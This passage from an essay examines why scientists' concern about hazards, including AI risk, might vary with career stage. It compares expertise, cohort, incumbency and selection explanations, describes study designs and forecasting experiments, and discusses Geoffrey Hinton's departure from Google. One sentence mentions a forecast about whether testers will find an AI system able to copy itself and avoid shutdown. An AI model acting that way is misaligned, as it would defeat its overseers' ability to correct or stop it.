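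Researchers can learn more from data on the causes. Fosse and Winship mention a study of women's employment that used the unemployment rate in place of the calendar year. For a hazard, a researcher could use the number of serious accidents reported each year, provided that it doesn't rise in a straight line. Suppose one accident in 2026 caused the whole 2.5-point rise. Under Model A, the group from 2003 would score 10, 9.5, 9, 11, 10.5 and 10 in successive years from 2023 to 2028. Under Model B it would score 10 every year, so annual surveys would distinguish the two models. The researcher would still have to assume that nothing else changed everyone's views in the years without an accident.

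Winship and Harding took this further in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models*, using data on political alienation. Their model included the unemployment rate, the Watergate scandal, education and church attendance, among other causes, and they concluded that events of the time mattered most. Measuring several causes also let them check whether the model as a whole fitted the data, which is impossible for Models A and B.

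A more basic objection is that the three effects may not be separate and additive. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) points out that training date depends on the other two variables. If t is the calendar year and a is years of experience, then training date is c = t − a, and c² = t² − 2ta + a². The middle term multiplies calendar year by experience, which means the same event can affect junior and senior people differently. A laboratory accident might frighten students for life and hardly trouble their professors. On this view, a researcher should look for cohort effects by checking whether an event changed newcomers' views more than those of established scientists. The invented scores contain no such effect, because the event in Model A changes everyone's score equally.

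### What each explanation predicts

Even proof of Model A would settle only part of the question. Researchers learn more as the years pass, but they also acquire laboratories, patents and reputations, so a fall in concern with experience fits both the expertise and the incumbency explanations. Their other predictions differ:

| Explanation | Who should be less concerned | What should change their concern |
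|---|---|---|
| Expertise | People who know the relevant facts when tested and forecast accurately, at any career stage | Learning more |
| Cohort | People who trained in the same period | Very little, so the gap follows the group into retirement |
| Incumbency | People with more at stake, among those with equal experience and knowledge | Retiring, leaving a company or changing topic |
| Selection | People who were already calmer when they entered | Nothing, though the average shifts as worried people leave |

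Testing the expertise prediction requires measuring knowledge directly. The AI experts in Field's survey only rated their own familiarity with safety research. Questions with known answers would be better, and they should cover the hazard as well as the technology. The answers must also be accurate, because a whole profession can learn the same mistaken fact and score well on a test that counts it as correct.

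A researcher could test for incumbency bias by comparing two 50-year-old chemists who score the same on a test of expertise, but only one of whom holds the patent on a compound. If the patent holder rates that compound safer than the other chemist does, but they agree about every other compound, the patent is the likely reason. Retirement is a less clean test because a retired professor still has a reputation to protect. Supporters of the incumbency explanation should therefore say in advance which stake matters. Otherwise, if retired professors don't change their views, supporters can explain that by saying their reputations were still at stake.

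Selection and training are hard to tell apart in people who already have a PhD. Surveying doctoral students in their first week and again when they finish would separate the two effects, because training can't explain a difference that existed when they arrived. All four explanations could also be partly true, in which case it would be useful to estimate the size of each effect.

### Following people who leave

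A study that follows researchers for decades should recruit newcomers in each round and keep contacting people who quit. Suppose the average concern in one entering class falls from 14 to 10 over twenty years. If the people who stayed averaged 14 on arrival, they became less concerned. If they already averaged 10 on arrival, the fall came from more worried colleagues leaving.

Such a study could also record each person's stake and test their knowledge in every round. It would be slow, and a scientist who had answered the same questions five times might repeat old answers out of habit.

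### Giving people the same argument

Researchers can get an answer sooner by choosing at random who reads which argument. Random groups differ only by chance, so any larger difference between them must come from what they read. Field's experiment had only about 28 readers for each text, and splitting them into junior and senior would leave about 14 in each group, far too few to detect a modest difference.

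An experiment of this kind should measure changes in odds, because changes in percentage points are misleading. After one alarming study, the toxicologist with 48 false alarms went from 2 to 14 per cent, and the junior colleague with three went from 20 to 67. The colleague's rise was much larger in percentage points, but both multiplied their odds by eight, the toxicologist from 1:49 to 8:49 and the colleague from 1:4 to 8:4. This was the right response to a study that was eight times likelier to appear if the compound was harmful than if it was not.

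Incumbency bias should show up as a weaker response to alarming evidence than to equally strong reassuring evidence. For example, a scientist might start with a 20 per cent estimate of a risk and read a study strong enough to change the odds by a factor of eight. A reassuring study should lower the estimate to about 3 per cent, and an alarming one should raise it to about 67 per cent. A scientist who would go to 3 per cent after the reassuring study but only to 40 per cent after the alarming one is multiplying the odds by less than three in the second case, when the evidence justifies eight.

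Expertise can produce the same lopsided pattern. An experienced toxicologist may know that high-dose animal studies exaggerate the danger to people, and so have a sound reason to give alarming results less weight. To tell expertise from incumbency, researchers need to compare experienced people who have a stake with equally experienced people who don't.

### An adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, followed up the forecasting tournament on human extinction by testing whether prolonged argument brings people closer to agreement on AI risk. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting, and discussing the question in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project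 and the median concerned participant 31.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but the changes in odds were small and fairly similar, with the sceptics' odds rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics', down from about 330. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

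Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace this gap to more general outlooks. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

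The sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory would. One of the most informative questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A negative answer would make the concerned group less worried. Another informative question was whether the participants' peers would change their minds, which suggests that people partly take their views from those around them.

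The project wasn't designed to separate expertise from the other explanations, and it can't. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed, and did not divide them by seniority. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, or by people in the effective altruism movement. Differences in opinion therefore overlapped with differences in profession and social circle. A study of this question would recruit senior and junior scientists from one field without regard to their opinions, and record what each had at stake.

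Listening to scientists' arguments would not be enough to tell expertise, cohort and incumbency apart. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which mapped the arguments about AI risk that leading figures made on a popular podcast, found that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas of cause and effect, and less in their moral values. But it covers only the reasoning people express, which may not be what led them to their opinions. A scientist with incumbency bias and one with good evidence could give an interviewer the same reasons.

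### Scoring forecasts and hiding the field

Short-term forecasts offer a check on expertise. A researcher could ask senior and junior scientists to estimate the probability of twenty events in their field over the next year, such as product recalls or laboratory infections, and then calculate each group's Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose the senior group gives every event 10 per cent and the junior group 30 per cent. If two of the twenty happen, the seniors score 0.09 and the juniors 0.13, so the seniors' lower estimates were justified. If six happen, the seniors score 0.25 and the juniors 0.21, so the juniors were more accurate.

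Including questions about successes would help detect bias. Scientists who know little should make mistakes in both directions, whereas those protecting their work should expect too few accidents and perhaps too many breakthroughs. The sample would have to be large. The 2022 tournament had 89 experts, according to Hadshar, and dividing them by subject and career stage would leave a handful in each group. Good scores on yearly questions are also weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters, since accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions hardly correlated with estimates of long-term risk.

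Hiding the source of a hazard would more directly test how scientists judge risks from their own field. Slovic and colleagues came close to this when they asked toxicologists to judge four animal studies of an unnamed chemical. A fuller test would give virologists the same description of an invented hazard, including its accident rate and safeguards, but tell half of them that it came from a virus laboratory and the other half that it came from a chemical plant. If the first half rated the risk lower, the label alone must have caused the difference.

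Even that would not prove bias, because virologists may know of safeguards in their laboratories that the description left out, and reasonably allow for them. Including former virologists, who know the laboratories but no longer depend on them, would help show whether knowledge or having a stake in the field lowers the estimate. The description would also have to leave out details that let specialists guess the true field, but they would then have less information to apply their expertise to.

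### When a scientist changes employer

Leaving a company can immediately remove a scientist's financial stake without changing what they know. If the incumbency explanation is right, researchers should become more concerned after they leave and less concerned after they join. As in Azoulay and colleagues' study of star scientists, the comparison needs a control group, here similar colleagues who stay, because events may change everyone's views at the same time.

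The main difficulty is that people choose when to leave. Someone who becomes frightened of a product may resign because of that fear, so the concern would have caused the departure. Departures that employees didn't choose, such as when a company closes a laboratory or enforces a fixed retirement age, would make a fairer test. The answers should also be anonymous, both before and after the departure, because former employees can say things in public that current employees can't.

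Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, announced at the start of May 2023, shows these difficulties in a single career. Hinton had worked there since 2013, after the company bought his start-up for $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google. At first sight this fits the incumbency explanation, since a researcher with a large stake warned of the dangers once he had given it up.

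The order of events complicates that reading. When asked which uses of AI concerned him in a January 2023 interview for On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton named autonomous weapons and did not mention extinction. According to TIME (2023), he had a "slow eureka moment" in February, when he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain. In a television interview published on 25 March, he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. So he changed his mind, and said so in public, while Google still employed him.

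That order suggests that the worry led to the resignation, but it doesn't rule out incumbency bias. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton later said that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. He was already 75 when his views shifted. If he knew that his time at Google was nearly over, his stake had begun to shrink before February, and the incumbency explanation would also fit his change of mind.

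Hinton also kept a stake in AI after he left Google. He said he was not selling his investment, according to a 2023 press release from MIT Technology Review, and he remained famous for the methods he was warning about. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton did not think Google had done anything wrong.

Hinton gave a technical reason for his change of mind. Many copies of a digital model can learn separately and instantly share what they learn, which people can't do. Fortune (2023) reported that he told an interviewer he had "suddenly switched my views". Someone who had learned something new would say this, but so would someone with a motive they hadn't noticed. The timing fits a period effect equally well, because he changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Yoshua Bengio changed his mind the same year without leaving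 his university, so leaving an employer can't have been necessary for such a change.

Hinton's public statements may also have changed more than his beliefs. In an interview with Lazarus (2023), *The godfather of AI*, he spoke of "inevitable self-censorship" among company employees. Yet he had been gloomy in public years before. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes him telling the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a conference that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. He then thought human-level AI would arrive no earlier than 2070. By 2023 he expected it much sooner, and he had come to fear the machines themselves as well as the people using them.

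We can't know what Geoffrey Hinton would have thought about AI risk had he stayed at Google in 2023. His case became famous because he left and gave a warning, and newspapers don't report on researchers who leave a company without changing their views. A fair test would start from a list of everyone who left, including those whose views didn't change.
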